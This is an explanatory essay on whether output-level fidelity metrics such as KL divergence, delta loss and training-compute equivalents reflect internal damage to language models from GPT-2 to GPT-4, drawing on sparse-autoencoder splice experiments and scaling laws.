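# Do output-level fidelity metrics track internal structure as language models scale from GPT-2 to GPT-4?

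## What output fidelity and internal structure mean

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers may alter a model by rounding its weights so that it fits on smaller hardware, deleting parts to find out what they do, or replacing internal signals with simplified copies that a person can inspect. An output fidelity metric measures how closely the altered model's predictions match the original's. Such metrics take little compute and work on any model whose output probabilities are available.

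Most people who report output fidelity metrics also want to know whether the inside of the model still works as it did. How well the metrics indicate this may depend on the model's size. The small version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. GPT-4, released in 2023, is vastly larger, though OpenAI has never published a figure. A change that shifts both models' predictions by the same amount may do more damage inside one than the other.

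### How a transformer arrives at its probabilities

GPT-2 and GPT-4 are both transformers, and a transformer builds its prediction by addition. For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. That vector opens the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Its attention module brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal computations of neural networks, write the two steps as

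$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. (They leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Follow the recursion back to the start, and the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have written so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, developed this picture. It has a practical use: since the later layers receive nothing except the stream, a researcher can stop the model at one layer, change the vectors there, and let the rest of the network run on from the changed values.

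After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix, the unembedding, which yields one score for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). The softmax function turns the scores $s_i$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Every output metric depends on the network only through this last step. If something in the stream doesn't affect the scores for the given text, losing it doesn't change the probabilities.

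### Scoring the output

The basic quantity is cross-entropy loss. Take real text, look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms over all $T$ positions:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^{L}$. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

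Delta loss is the rise in cross-entropy caused by changing the model, $\Delta L = L_{\text{changed}} - L_{\text{original}}$. The original loss is subtracted because even an unchanged model has a loss well above zero. A delta loss of $\Delta L$ multiplies perplexity by $e^{\Delta L}$, whatever the original loss.

KL divergence ignores which token came next and compares the two models' whole distributions. With $P$ for the original's probabilities and $Q$ for the changed model's,

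$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

at each position, averaged over positions. Suppose that the vocabulary has only three tokens, and that a change moves the probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The first token contributes 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.108, the second 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.081, and the third nothing, so the divergence is about 0.027 nats. (The order matters a little. With the two distributions swapped, the answer is 0.029.)

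Delta loss on the same example depends on which token comes next in the text. The loss rises by 0.154 nats if the first token comes next and falls by 0.405 if the second does. The average weighted by the original model's probabilities is 0.027 nats, the same as the KL divergence, because KL divergence is the expected delta loss on text written by the original model. Text written by people has different token frequencies. If the true frequencies were (0.65, 0.25, 0.10), halfway between the two models' probabilities, delta loss would be −0.001, which would suggest almost no change even though the KL divergence would still be 0.027. KL divergence is therefore the better measure of output divergence, meaning how far the changed model's probabilities lie from the original's, and delta loss is a rougher substitute.

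Much of the literature instead reports a fraction of loss recovered, for cases where a reconstruction takes the place of some internal activation. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the usual form:

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than deleting the activation scores 0. The score depends heavily on how the activation is deleted. If the original loss is 3.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.1, the score is 98.75% when deletion gives a loss of 11, but 95% when deletion gives a loss of 5. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set the activation to zero, which can make weak reconstructions look good, while *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces it with the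 batch average. Two papers can therefore report different percentages for the same delta loss. Fidelity can also be reported as a compute equivalent, the share of the original training compute that would yield a model with the changed model's loss.

### The splice-in test

These reconstructions mostly come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of coefficients $z$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder uses them to add up the matching directions into an approximation $\hat h$. Training reduces the error $\|h - \hat h\|^2$ while keeping the number of non-zero coefficients small. Each direction is a feature, a candidate unit of the model's computation, and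 researchers hope it stands for something a person can name. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations.

The approximation is never exact, so researchers test whether the missing part mattered to the model:

1. Run the original model on text that the SAE never trained on. Keep its next-token probabilities and its loss.
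2. Run the model again on the same text, pause at the layer where the SAE belongs, and record the activation at every token position.
3. Pass each activation through the SAE and write the reconstruction into the stream in its place.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the forward pass.
5. Compare the new probabilities with the old ones, by KL divergence, delta loss or both.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) runs this test on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each. It also does a run with the activation replaced by zeros, which gives the baseline for the fraction of loss recovered. This is an ablation, which means replacing an activation with zero, an average, or a value from another prompt. The choice of layer also matters. Gao and colleagues spliced at layer 8 in GPT-2 small, which they count as three quarters of the way through, and five sixths of the way through GPT-4.

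*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports how such splices affect loss in nine models, using 256 sequences for each. Five of the models appear below, with perplexities calculated from the losses.

| Model | Original loss (nats) | Delta loss (nats) | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 52.3, 56.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 24.3, 27.1 |
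| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 19.4, 24.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 15.3, 16.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 17.9, 19.4 |

The table's figures for GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with some 70 times as many parameters, differ by about a ten-thousandth of a nat. This close match does not establish that the two SAEs preserve their models equally well. Each model has its own SAE, and a better or worse one would change the figure. The model families also split text into tokens differently, so a nat per token is not quite the same unit from row to row. Even without these differences, the table would contain no measurement of anything inside the models.

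### Three senses of internal structure

Internal damage is the change in a model's representations, features or circuits, measured inside the model. Results for one of these three do not carry over to the others.

**Geometry of representations.** Feed $N$ samples to the original model and stack the vectors from one layer into a table $R$, with a row per sample and a column per dimension. The changed model gives a second table, $R'$. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey more than thirty scores for comparing such tables, and a good part of what separates the scores is which differences they ignore. The simplest is a linear fit: find the matrix that best predicts $R'$ from $R$, and report the share of the variation it explains. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $R$ and one of the columns of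 $R'$ that correlate as strongly as possible, then for further such pairs uncorrelated with those already found, and averages the correlations. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) works on pairs of samples. It measures whether samples that lie close together in one table also lie close together in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for tables with centred columns its linear form is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\|R^{\top}R'\|_F^2}{\|R^{\top}R\|_F\,\|R'^{\top}R'\|_F}$$

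where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

CCA treats two tables as identical if any invertible linear map takes one to the other. Klabunde and colleagues describe the dispute over whether it should. One side argues that such a map changes nothing important, because the next layer could undo it. On the other side, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that no score with this property can measure meaningful similarity when the representation has more dimensions than there are samples. The paper proposed CKA, which ignores only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling (and shifts, once the columns are centred). This limit matters when comparing models of different sizes. On 5,000 samples, CCA can detect damage in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions. In GPT-3, which has 12,288, it would give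 a near-perfect score after almost any change, so the larger model would appear more robust only because it is wider.

CKA can also be insensitive to some changes in a representation. By the formula above, deleting one of 100 independent directions with equal variance lowers CKA only to 0.995.

**The set of features.** If that deleted direction was the model's only record of, say, whether a sentence is in French, the model has lost a feature even though its geometry is almost intact. To detect such losses, researchers apply the original model's SAE dictionary to the changed model and check which features still activate on the same tokens. Feature survival is the share of features whose activations in the changed model correlate above 0.9 with those in the original. This share depends on the dictionary used. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found for a concept may be only one of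 several ways the model represents it, so the model may still represent the concept after losing the feature.

A causal circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. A well-known one, which Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left, Tom wrote to" with the name that has appeared only once. Researchers find circuits through interventions such as activation patching, in which they replace one component's activation with its value from a different prompt and measure how much the output changes. To check a finished circuit, they replace everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's output. Damage to a circuit means that different components now produce the behaviour, or that the same components produce it by a different route.

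A change can preserve one of these and damage another, so a claim that it "preserves the internals" is incomplete without specifying which one. Deleting the French direction damages the features but barely changes the geometry. In a simple layered network, stretching a layer's activations along some directions and compensating in the weights that take them as input lowers CKA without changing the computation. Circuits can also change while outputs stay steady. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours run through redundant pathways, so if someone removes one attention head, another may take over its function. A diagram of the old circuit would then be wrong even though the model's answers are still right.

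### The question, stated exactly

A damage curve plots output divergence and internal damage against each other for one model, one kind of change (rounding the weights, for example) and one of the three senses of structure. Each point shows both measurements at one strength of the change, and the strength increases along the curve.

*Tracking* means that the curve rises for a single model. If it holds, a researcher can rank two versions of that model by their divergence and trust the ranking. Theory does little to guarantee tracking. Klabunde and colleagues point out that when two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole gap, but similar outputs don't show whether the representations are similar. Tracking may still hold in practice, but only experiments can establish it. Karvonen and colleagues scored SAEs of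 several designs on Gemma-2-2B. The Matryoshka design did slightly worse than its rivals on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction but substantially better at keeping separate concepts in separate features. This is only a hint that tracking may fail, because the scores evaluate the SAE and don't directly measure damage to the model.

*Comparability* is the further claim that the curve is the same for different models, so that a divergence of 0.02 nats goes with as much internal damage in GPT-2 as in GPT-4. Tracking does not imply comparability. Suppose a small model loses 5% of its features when rounding its weights produces a divergence of 0.01 nats, and 10% at 0.02 nats, while a large model loses 20% and 40%. Damage rises with divergence in both models, so divergence correctly ranks the versions of each. But if a lab set its tolerance at 0.02 nats because a 10% loss seemed acceptable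 in the small model, the same tolerance would allow a 40% loss in the large one. It could equally well be the small model that loses more at a given divergence.

The distinction matters because much of the detailed work has been done on small models. The name-completion circuit and a much-studied circuit for comparing numbers both come from GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues had access to GPT-4 itself, but they present several of their measures of feature quality mainly on GPT-2 small and say that some of their results come from only one of the two model classes. Compute is a large part of the reason. According to Barez and colleagues, training a dictionary that covers all the MLPs of a 9-billion-parameter model can already take thousands of GPU-hours. Outsiders also cannot inspect GPT-4's internals, though open-weight models of its class now exist. Output divergence, by contrast, takes about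 two forward passes to measure at any size. Calibrating it against internal damage in a small model and applying the result to a larger one is sound only if comparability holds, or if some conversion between the two scales can replace it.

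## The case for taking output divergence at face value

The simplest view is that a divergence of 0.02 nats means the same thing in GPT-2 and GPT-4. On this view, divergence already measures what matters about a change and needs no conversion.

The argument starts from the premise that researchers study a model's internals to explain what the model does, so of two explanations they should prefer the one that accounts for more of its behaviour. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) adopt this premise explicitly in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They trained SAEs to minimise KL divergence and expected readers to cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. They replied that interpretability research should aim to explain the network's performance anyway, so it makes sense to optimise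 close proxies for it.

The next premise is that such an account should leave out internal differences that never reach the output. Braun and colleagues give a good example from layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Activations there vary most along a direction that almost exactly matches that of some very large values at the first token of the context. One of their SAEs reproduced this component well at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) and badly everywhere else (0.262). To test whether that mattered, they replaced the component at all later positions with its value from unrelated text. This changed the output by only 0.01 nats, less than for any other of the 30 directions with the most variance. An SAE trained purely on reconstruction preserved the component, and it had 593 features in a cluster pointing away from that direction, while the other SAE had two. On the behavioural view, those features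 describe something that the model hardly uses.

The last premise is that KL divergence accounts for the probability of every token in the vocabulary and requires no theory of what features look like. Most internal measures require one. For example, Gao and colleagues scored their SAEs on 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language, by finding the single feature that best predicted each answer. They point out that this test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. KL divergence still depends on the choice of text. When Braun and colleagues call a feature functionally important, they mean important for behaviour on the training distribution, and a difference that doesn't appear on ordinary web text might appear on another kind of text.

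### Reconstruction error and the output

The argument would be of little practical use if output divergence bore no relation to what happens inside a model. Gao and colleagues found a regular relation for SAEs. They fixed the number of active features at 128 per token, varied only the size of the dictionary, and compared each SAE's reconstruction error $E$ with the effect of splicing it in. The points followed a power law,

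$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx a\,E^{\,b}$$

with constants $a$ and $b$, and delta loss followed one too. Under a power law, halving the error divides the divergence by the same factor wherever one starts. They ran the comparison on GPT-2 small and got consistent results on GPT-4, although they had less confidence in the GPT-4 runs.

This is good evidence that output-level metrics track internal structure, within limits. The relation between reconstruction error and loss depends on the design of the SAE. At equal reconstruction error, TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients and set the rest to zero, raised the loss less than other designs did, so the location of an error within the activation matters as well as its size. The relation also broke down when the number of active features was changed after training. Raising that number well above its training value made reconstruction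 error substantially worse but affected the loss much less. So a researcher can infer reconstruction error from KL divergence among SAEs that differ only in dictionary size, but not among SAEs in general.

Reconstruction error is also a crude measure of internal damage, since it gives a distance at one layer and doesn't show which features were lost. The fact that two models each follow a power law isn't evidence that they are comparable unless the parameters $a$ and $b$ are the same in both.

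### Training on the output alone

If behaviour is all that an explanation has to match, an SAE might as well learn from behaviour directly. Braun and colleagues tried this by comparing three training losses. The standard loss adds to the reconstruction error a penalty, weighted by $\phi$, on the use of many features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \|h_\ell - \hat h_\ell\|^2 + \phi\,\|z\|_1$$

End-to-end training splices the SAE's output into the frozen model and penalises the resulting KL divergence instead of the reconstruction error:

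$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \phi\,\|z\|_1$$

The third loss adds the squared difference between the original model's activations and the spliced model's activations at every layer after the SAE. It still does not directly penalize the error at the SAE's own layer.

They trained all three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small, using 400,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and dictionaries of 46,080 features. They picked three SAEs from layer 6 with similar delta losses to examine more closely.

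| Training loss | Active features per token | Features in use | Delta loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The output-trained SAE did as well as the standard one with 40% as many active features. With the number of active features held equal, both new kinds of SAE had less than 45% of the standard SAE's delta loss. Some of what a standard SAE learns evidently does little to explain predictions, as the behavioural argument would suggest. The new kinds took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

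The activations in later layers are harder to reconcile with the argument. After splicing in the output-only SAE, Braun and colleagues found much larger errors at every subsequent layer than with the standard SAE, even though the two had almost the same delta loss. Some of this came from scale, since the output-only SAE's reconstructions at layer 6 averaged 31% of the original length, against 92% for the standard SAE. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each module uses it, so much of the shrinkage doesn't affect the later computation. Correcting for length greatly reduced the errors, but the overall pattern remained. Retraining the output-only SAE from a different random seed also gave quite different features, whereas the other two kinds of SAE found similar features each time. Braun and colleagues take this to suggest that many sets of features can produce the same output by different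 paths through the network.

Braun and colleagues cared about the path to the output, though a strict behaviourist could accept all this and call the path irrelevant. They worried that an SAE might rely on a transformation in a later layer that the original model never uses, or uses for another purpose, so they added the later-layer term to discourage it. That concern only makes sense to someone who wants an explanation to match more than the output. With the term added, later-layer errors became very close to the standard SAE's, and the SAE kept most of the reduction in active features.

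The result also means that a divergence of 0.144 nats can accompany very different internal errors in the same layer of the same model, which limits what a KL figure can reveal about internals. A low divergence is some evidence that an SAE trained only to reconstruct activations kept what the later layers need, but if the SAE was trained to minimise divergence, the same figure may show only that training succeeded. This does not refute the claim that divergence tracks internal structure, because a damage curve covers one kind of change at a time.

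A compromise is to keep the reconstruction term throughout training and add the KL term late. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) compares full end-to-end training with a schedule that adds the KL term only for the last 25 million of 500 million training tokens. The comparison uses Pythia-160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, and Gemma-2-2B.

### KL divergence or delta loss?

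People who accept the behavioural argument still disagree about which behaviour to count. Some think an explanation only needs to capture what helps the model predict correctly, a view that delta loss fits. On this view, a splice that lowers the probability of the correct token has probably destroyed something of interest, but if it only shifts probability among wrong tokens, the difference may be noise that needs no explanation. Others think an explanation should also reproduce the model's errors and uncertainty, because they are part of its behaviour too.

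Suppose a model gives 0.90 to a wrong token, 0.05 to the right one and 0.05 to a third, and that a splice changes these to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. The loss on this token falls by 2.20 nats, which delta loss counts as a large improvement, while KL divergence counts the change as a departure of 0.42 nats from the original. The spliced model would do little to explain why the original was so confidently wrong, because it favors the wrong token only slightly. KL divergence also counts less noise than it might seem to, since tokens with low probability under the original model carry little weight.

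A recent SAE method shows the same conflict on real text. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, choose a different layer to reconstruct for each token. For every candidate layer they compute

$$s_\ell = \nabla_{h_\ell} \log p(x_{t+1}) \cdot h_\ell$$

a first-order estimate of how far the next token's log probability would fall if the activation at that layer were zero. They train a single SAE on the highest-scoring activation for each token, and in testing they write the reconstruction back at the chosen layer. Their main experiments use Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta, with 64 active features per token. The table compares the result with a TopK SAE at a fixed layer and with RouteSAE, which learns to choose its layer.

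| SAE | Reconstruction error | KL divergence, as reported | Delta loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.13 | 109 | +0.10 |
| RouteSAE | 0.17 | 83 | +0.11 |
| ScopeSAE | 0.24 | 495 | −0.20 |
| ScopeSAE after KL training | – | 98 | +0.07 |

The KL figures are too large to be nats per token. The code Zeng and colleagues describe appears to divide the total KL by the number of sequences. Each sequence has 512 tokens, so 495 probably corresponds to a little under 1 nat per token and 109 to about 0.2.

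ScopeSAE has the best delta loss of these, and its loss is lower than the original model's. But its KL divergence from the original is much larger than that of TopK or RouteSAE. In a further experiment, shown in the last row, Zeng and colleagues trained only the decoder to bring the output distribution back towards the original's. The divergence fell by four fifths and the improvement in loss disappeared. Some trade-off like this is unavoidable, since a perfect copy of the original would have a delta loss of zero.

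Zeng and colleagues regard the high divergence as harmless. They think the SAE removes parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction, which moves probability towards the correct token and therefore away from the original distribution. To support this, they split what the SAE had discarded into a part along the prediction gradient and a remainder at right angles to it. Adding back the remainder raised the loss by 0.33 nats, while adding back the part along the gradient lowered it by 0.11. Choosing layers by the model's own top prediction gave almost the same delta loss, −0.21, so the effect didn't depend on knowing the correct token.

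The breakdown by token makes it harder to accept that the divergence is harmless. Where the original model's top prediction was correct, the loss fell by 0.44 nats, and where it was wrong, the loss rose by 0.14. A model that had become more confident in its first choice would show the same pattern. Greater confidence may well improve a predictor, but an account of the original model should also get that model's confidence right. The premise about differences that never reach the output doesn't cover the discarded remainder, because restoring it changes the loss by a third of a nat. To call the divergence harmless, one has to replace "what the model does" with "what the model gets right" in the first premise.

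Reconstruction error mostly agrees with KL divergence here. ScopeSAE has nearly twice the error of the TopK SAE, and two older designs with still larger errors (0.36 each) have still larger divergences, of 651 and 659. The two metrics rank TopK and RouteSAE in opposite orders, but delta loss puts ScopeSAE at the wrong end of the ranking. The conflict also appears in other models. Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment on three more, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the loss fell in all of them. The smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had both the largest fall in loss (1.15 nats) and the largest divergence (851), so delta loss and KL divergence would rank it at opposite ends of the four. KL divergence is the better choice for judging fidelity to the original.

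### What the argument implies about scale

Taken at face value, equal divergences mean equal losses of behaviour, whatever the size of the model. The mathematics gives this some support, because KL divergence measures how easily an observer who knows both models' probabilities could tell them apart. On text written by the original model, each token shifts the observer's log odds towards the original by an average amount equal to the divergence. At 0.02 nats per token, an observer starting from even odds needs about 150 tokens (ln 20 ÷ 0.02) to reach odds of 20 to 1, whether the original is GPT-2 or GPT-4.

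Inferring equal internal damage from equal output divergence requires assuming that internal differences matter only if they affect the output. That assumption makes the conclusion true by definition, but it gives no reason to expect equal damage at equal divergence when damage is measured inside the model.

Inferring equal loss of *behaviour* from equal KL divergence assumes that KL divergence is a complete measure of behaviour. Comparing two SAEs in one model requires only that divergence rise as more behaviour is lost, but comparing different models also requires a nat to represent the same amount of behaviour in each. Counting every token's probability does not guarantee this. Suppose that a change to a large model ruins its arithmetic, adding 5 nats of divergence on one token in a thousand and none elsewhere. The average divergence is 0.005 nats. A small model that could never do arithmetic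 might reach the same average through slight shifts on every token, with no skill lost. An observer would need about the same amount of text, on average, to detect either change, but few people would say that the two models had lost equal amounts of behaviour. Doubt about whether a nat represents the same amount of behaviour in different models is the main reason for converting divergence into lost training compute instead.

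## The case for restating divergence as lost training compute

A language model's loss falls predictably with more training compute, so researchers can convert a loss into the compute needed to reach it. If a splice raises a model's loss to what half the training compute would have achieved, the splice's compute equivalent is 50%. Supporters of this unit argue that a rise of 0.1 nats represents far more lost training compute in a strong model than in a weak one, and that a figure in nats hides the difference.

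In the best-known example, Gao and colleagues spliced an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, relative to a baseline with the activation set to zero. Yet the spliced model's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Both figures are correct. They compare the same delta loss with different baselines. Zeroing the residual stream late in the network erases everything the earlier layers have written, leaving the model not much better than a random guess. A random guess among 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats. If zeroing adds 10 nats to GPT-4's loss, a score of 98.2% means a delta loss of 0.18 nats. That is small compared with 10 nats, but it can easily exceed what a developer gains by training with ten times the compute.

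Leo Gao made the same complaint in a forum discussion of *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. He wrote that GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss on this scale, though it obviously explains only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's capabilities. For example, if GPT-4 had a loss of 2 nats on some text, GPT-2 had a loss of 3, and zeroing gave a loss of 12, GPT-2 would score 90%.

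Two of that paper's authors replied. Arthur Conmy said they had used the baseline mostly for continuity with earlier work at Anthropic. Neel Nanda preferred to replace the activation with its mean, but he thought the choice irrelevant to their paper, which compared two SAE designs. He was right, because within one model the baseline only rescales delta loss and can't change which design scores better. The baseline fails for comparisons between models, because the gap between a working model and a random guess is 8 or 9 nats whether the model is weak or strong. A delta loss of 0.1 nats therefore scores about 99% in either.

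### From nats to training compute

The conversion relies on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many models of different sizes. The most widely used one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who in 2022 trained over 400 models and then a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. It gives the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens as

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

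The constant $E$ is the floor, the loss that would remain after unlimited training because text is partly unpredictable. Everything above it is reducible loss, $r = L - E$. Training compute $C$ is roughly $6ND$. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, show what happens when a developer splits compute between parameters and data in the best way. The best $N$ then grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, both fractions shrink at the same rate, and

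$$r = k\,C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

for some constant $k$. A change that adds $\Delta$ nats brings the reducible loss to $r + \Delta$. Call the compute equivalent $x$. A model trained with compute $xC$ has a reducible loss of $k(xC)^{-\gamma} = r\,x^{-\gamma}$, and setting this equal to $r + \Delta$ gives

$$x = \left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{r}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

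The result depends on the ratio of $\Delta$ to the reducible loss, so the same $\Delta$ amounts to more lost training compute for a strong model, which has less reducible loss. The table uses $\Delta$ = 0.1 nats. The reducible losses of 1.0 and 0.2 nats are illustrative, as is the round value $\gamma$ = 0.15. Of the other two values of $\gamma$, one comes from the original Chinchilla constants and the other from the re-estimate in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024).

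| | γ = 0.15 (illustrative) | γ = 0.155 (original fit) | γ = 0.178 (re-estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute equivalent at r = 1.0 | 53% | 54% | 59% |
| Compute equivalent at r = 0.2 | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Rise in reducible loss that leaves 10% | 41% | 43% | 51% |

If GPT-4 followed a curve like Chinchilla's, the last row implies that splicing the SAE into GPT-4 raised its reducible loss by 40% to 50%.

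The illustrative reducible losses are also about the right size. With the re-estimated constants, a model the size of GPT-2 small, trained on 20 tokens per parameter as Chinchilla was, has a reducible loss of 1.5 nats, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla. A splice that adds 0.1 nats raises the small model's loss to that of a model trained with 70% as much compute, and Chinchilla's to that of a model trained with 6% as much. If lost training compute is the right unit, a tolerance in nats chosen on GPT-2 is far too generous for a larger model.

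Within one model, the compute equivalent always falls as delta loss rises, so the conversion never changes the ranking of two splices. It therefore can't affect tracking and matters only for comparing models. It has a further advantage there, because differences in tokenization scale $\Delta$ and $r$ together and leave their ratio roughly the same.

Because the formula takes delta loss, it can give a splice a higher score for departing from the original. With a reducible loss of 1.0 and $\gamma$ = 0.15, ScopeSAE's delta loss of −0.20 nats would give a compute equivalent of more than 400%. That score might be fair as a measure of how well the splice predicts text, but it is absurd as a measure of how closely it matches the original model.

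### Why the same loss may cover more skills in a larger model

The argument so far shows that regaining 0.1 nats takes a lot of training compute in a large model, but not that more of the model has been lost. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers the missing link between the two. It proposes that a network's abilities consist of discrete skills, each of which the network either has or lacks. (The "quantization" in the title is unrelated to rounding weights.) Each skill is a computational module, such as one that retrieves a fact or carries out an algorithm. In this theory, the number of tokens a skill helps with ranges from many to very few, and well-trained networks learn the most useful skills first.

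Rank the skills by how often text calls for them, and suppose that the frequency of the $k$-th is proportional to $k^{-(s+1)}$. Suppose also that each skill, once learned, lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it. The reducible loss of a network that has learned the first $n$ skills comes from all the ones it still lacks. Adding up their frequencies gives

$$r \propto n^{-s}$$

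This has the same form as the scaling law for compute. If a splice destroys the rarest skills first, the surviving share is $(1 + \Delta/r)^{-1/s}$, which is the conversion formula with $s$ in place of $\gamma$.

In the theory, $s$ equals the exponent for parameters, which is near 0.35 in both Chinchilla fits. A model with a reducible loss of 0.2 nats would then have about 100 times as many skills as one with 1.0. If the small model has 300 skills and the large one 30,000, a 0.1-nat rise in loss destroys about 70 skills (24%) in the small model and about 20,000 (69%) in the large one. The large model loses a greater share because each of the skills it learns last contributes so little to its average loss. By contrast, two models with the same compute equivalent would keep the same share of their skills. At a compute equivalent of 10%, both would keep 37%.

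The conclusion depends on which skills the change destroys. Suppose it destroys skills at random, regardless of how common they are. The expected rise in loss is then the share of skills destroyed multiplied by the total reduction in loss from training, which is about 8 nats for the small model (10.8 for a random guess, minus a floor of 1.8 and the remaining 1.0 of reducible loss) and 8.8 for the large one. A rise of 0.1 nats would mean that the small model lost 1.3% of its skills and the large model 1.1%. Nats would therefore be comparable across sizes, and the fraction of loss recovered, which seemed to overstate fidelity above, would be almost exactly the share of skills that survived.

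SAEs seem more likely to lose rare skills than common ones. An SAE has a limited dictionary and is trained to reduce its average error, so it gains most by representing what occurs often. Gao and colleagues expected GPT-4 to need a very large number of features for a similar reason, and they found that larger models need larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error. Rounding the weights has no built-in bias toward common skills, since it disturbs common and rare ones together. The compute equivalent could therefore reflect internal damage well for one kind of change and poorly for another.

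Evidence for the theory is mixed. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task from 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law, and trained small networks on it. Loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, the networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss followed a smooth power law. They then recorded the loss on every token for the Pythia family of open models, which have 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. On a few tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at one model size. On most, it improved at several sizes, which fits the theory only if many skills contribute to one prediction. Unlike losses in the artificial task, losses on individual tokens also didn't divide into solved and unsolved groups.

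The Chinchilla constants provide a further check on the theory, which predicts a data exponent of $s/(s+1)$. With the original parameter exponent of 0.339, the prediction is 0.253, fairly close to Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted value of 0.285. With the re-estimated constants, the prediction is 0.258, but the fitted value is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. The re-estimate fits the data better but agrees less well with the theory. It could still hold that each later skill reduces loss by less, but the figures of 24% and 69% deserve little trust.

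### Objections to the measurement

In the forum discussion, Conmy objected that compute equivalents require a lot of computation. Delta loss requires only the model and the SAE, but the conversion also requires data on smaller language models. Gao replied that smaller models need little compute compared with the large one and that many model series already include them. OpenAI was especially well placed to do the conversion because, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts, it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Outsiders who want to convert the loss from a splice into compute, for a model with no smaller versions, must use someone else's scaling curve.

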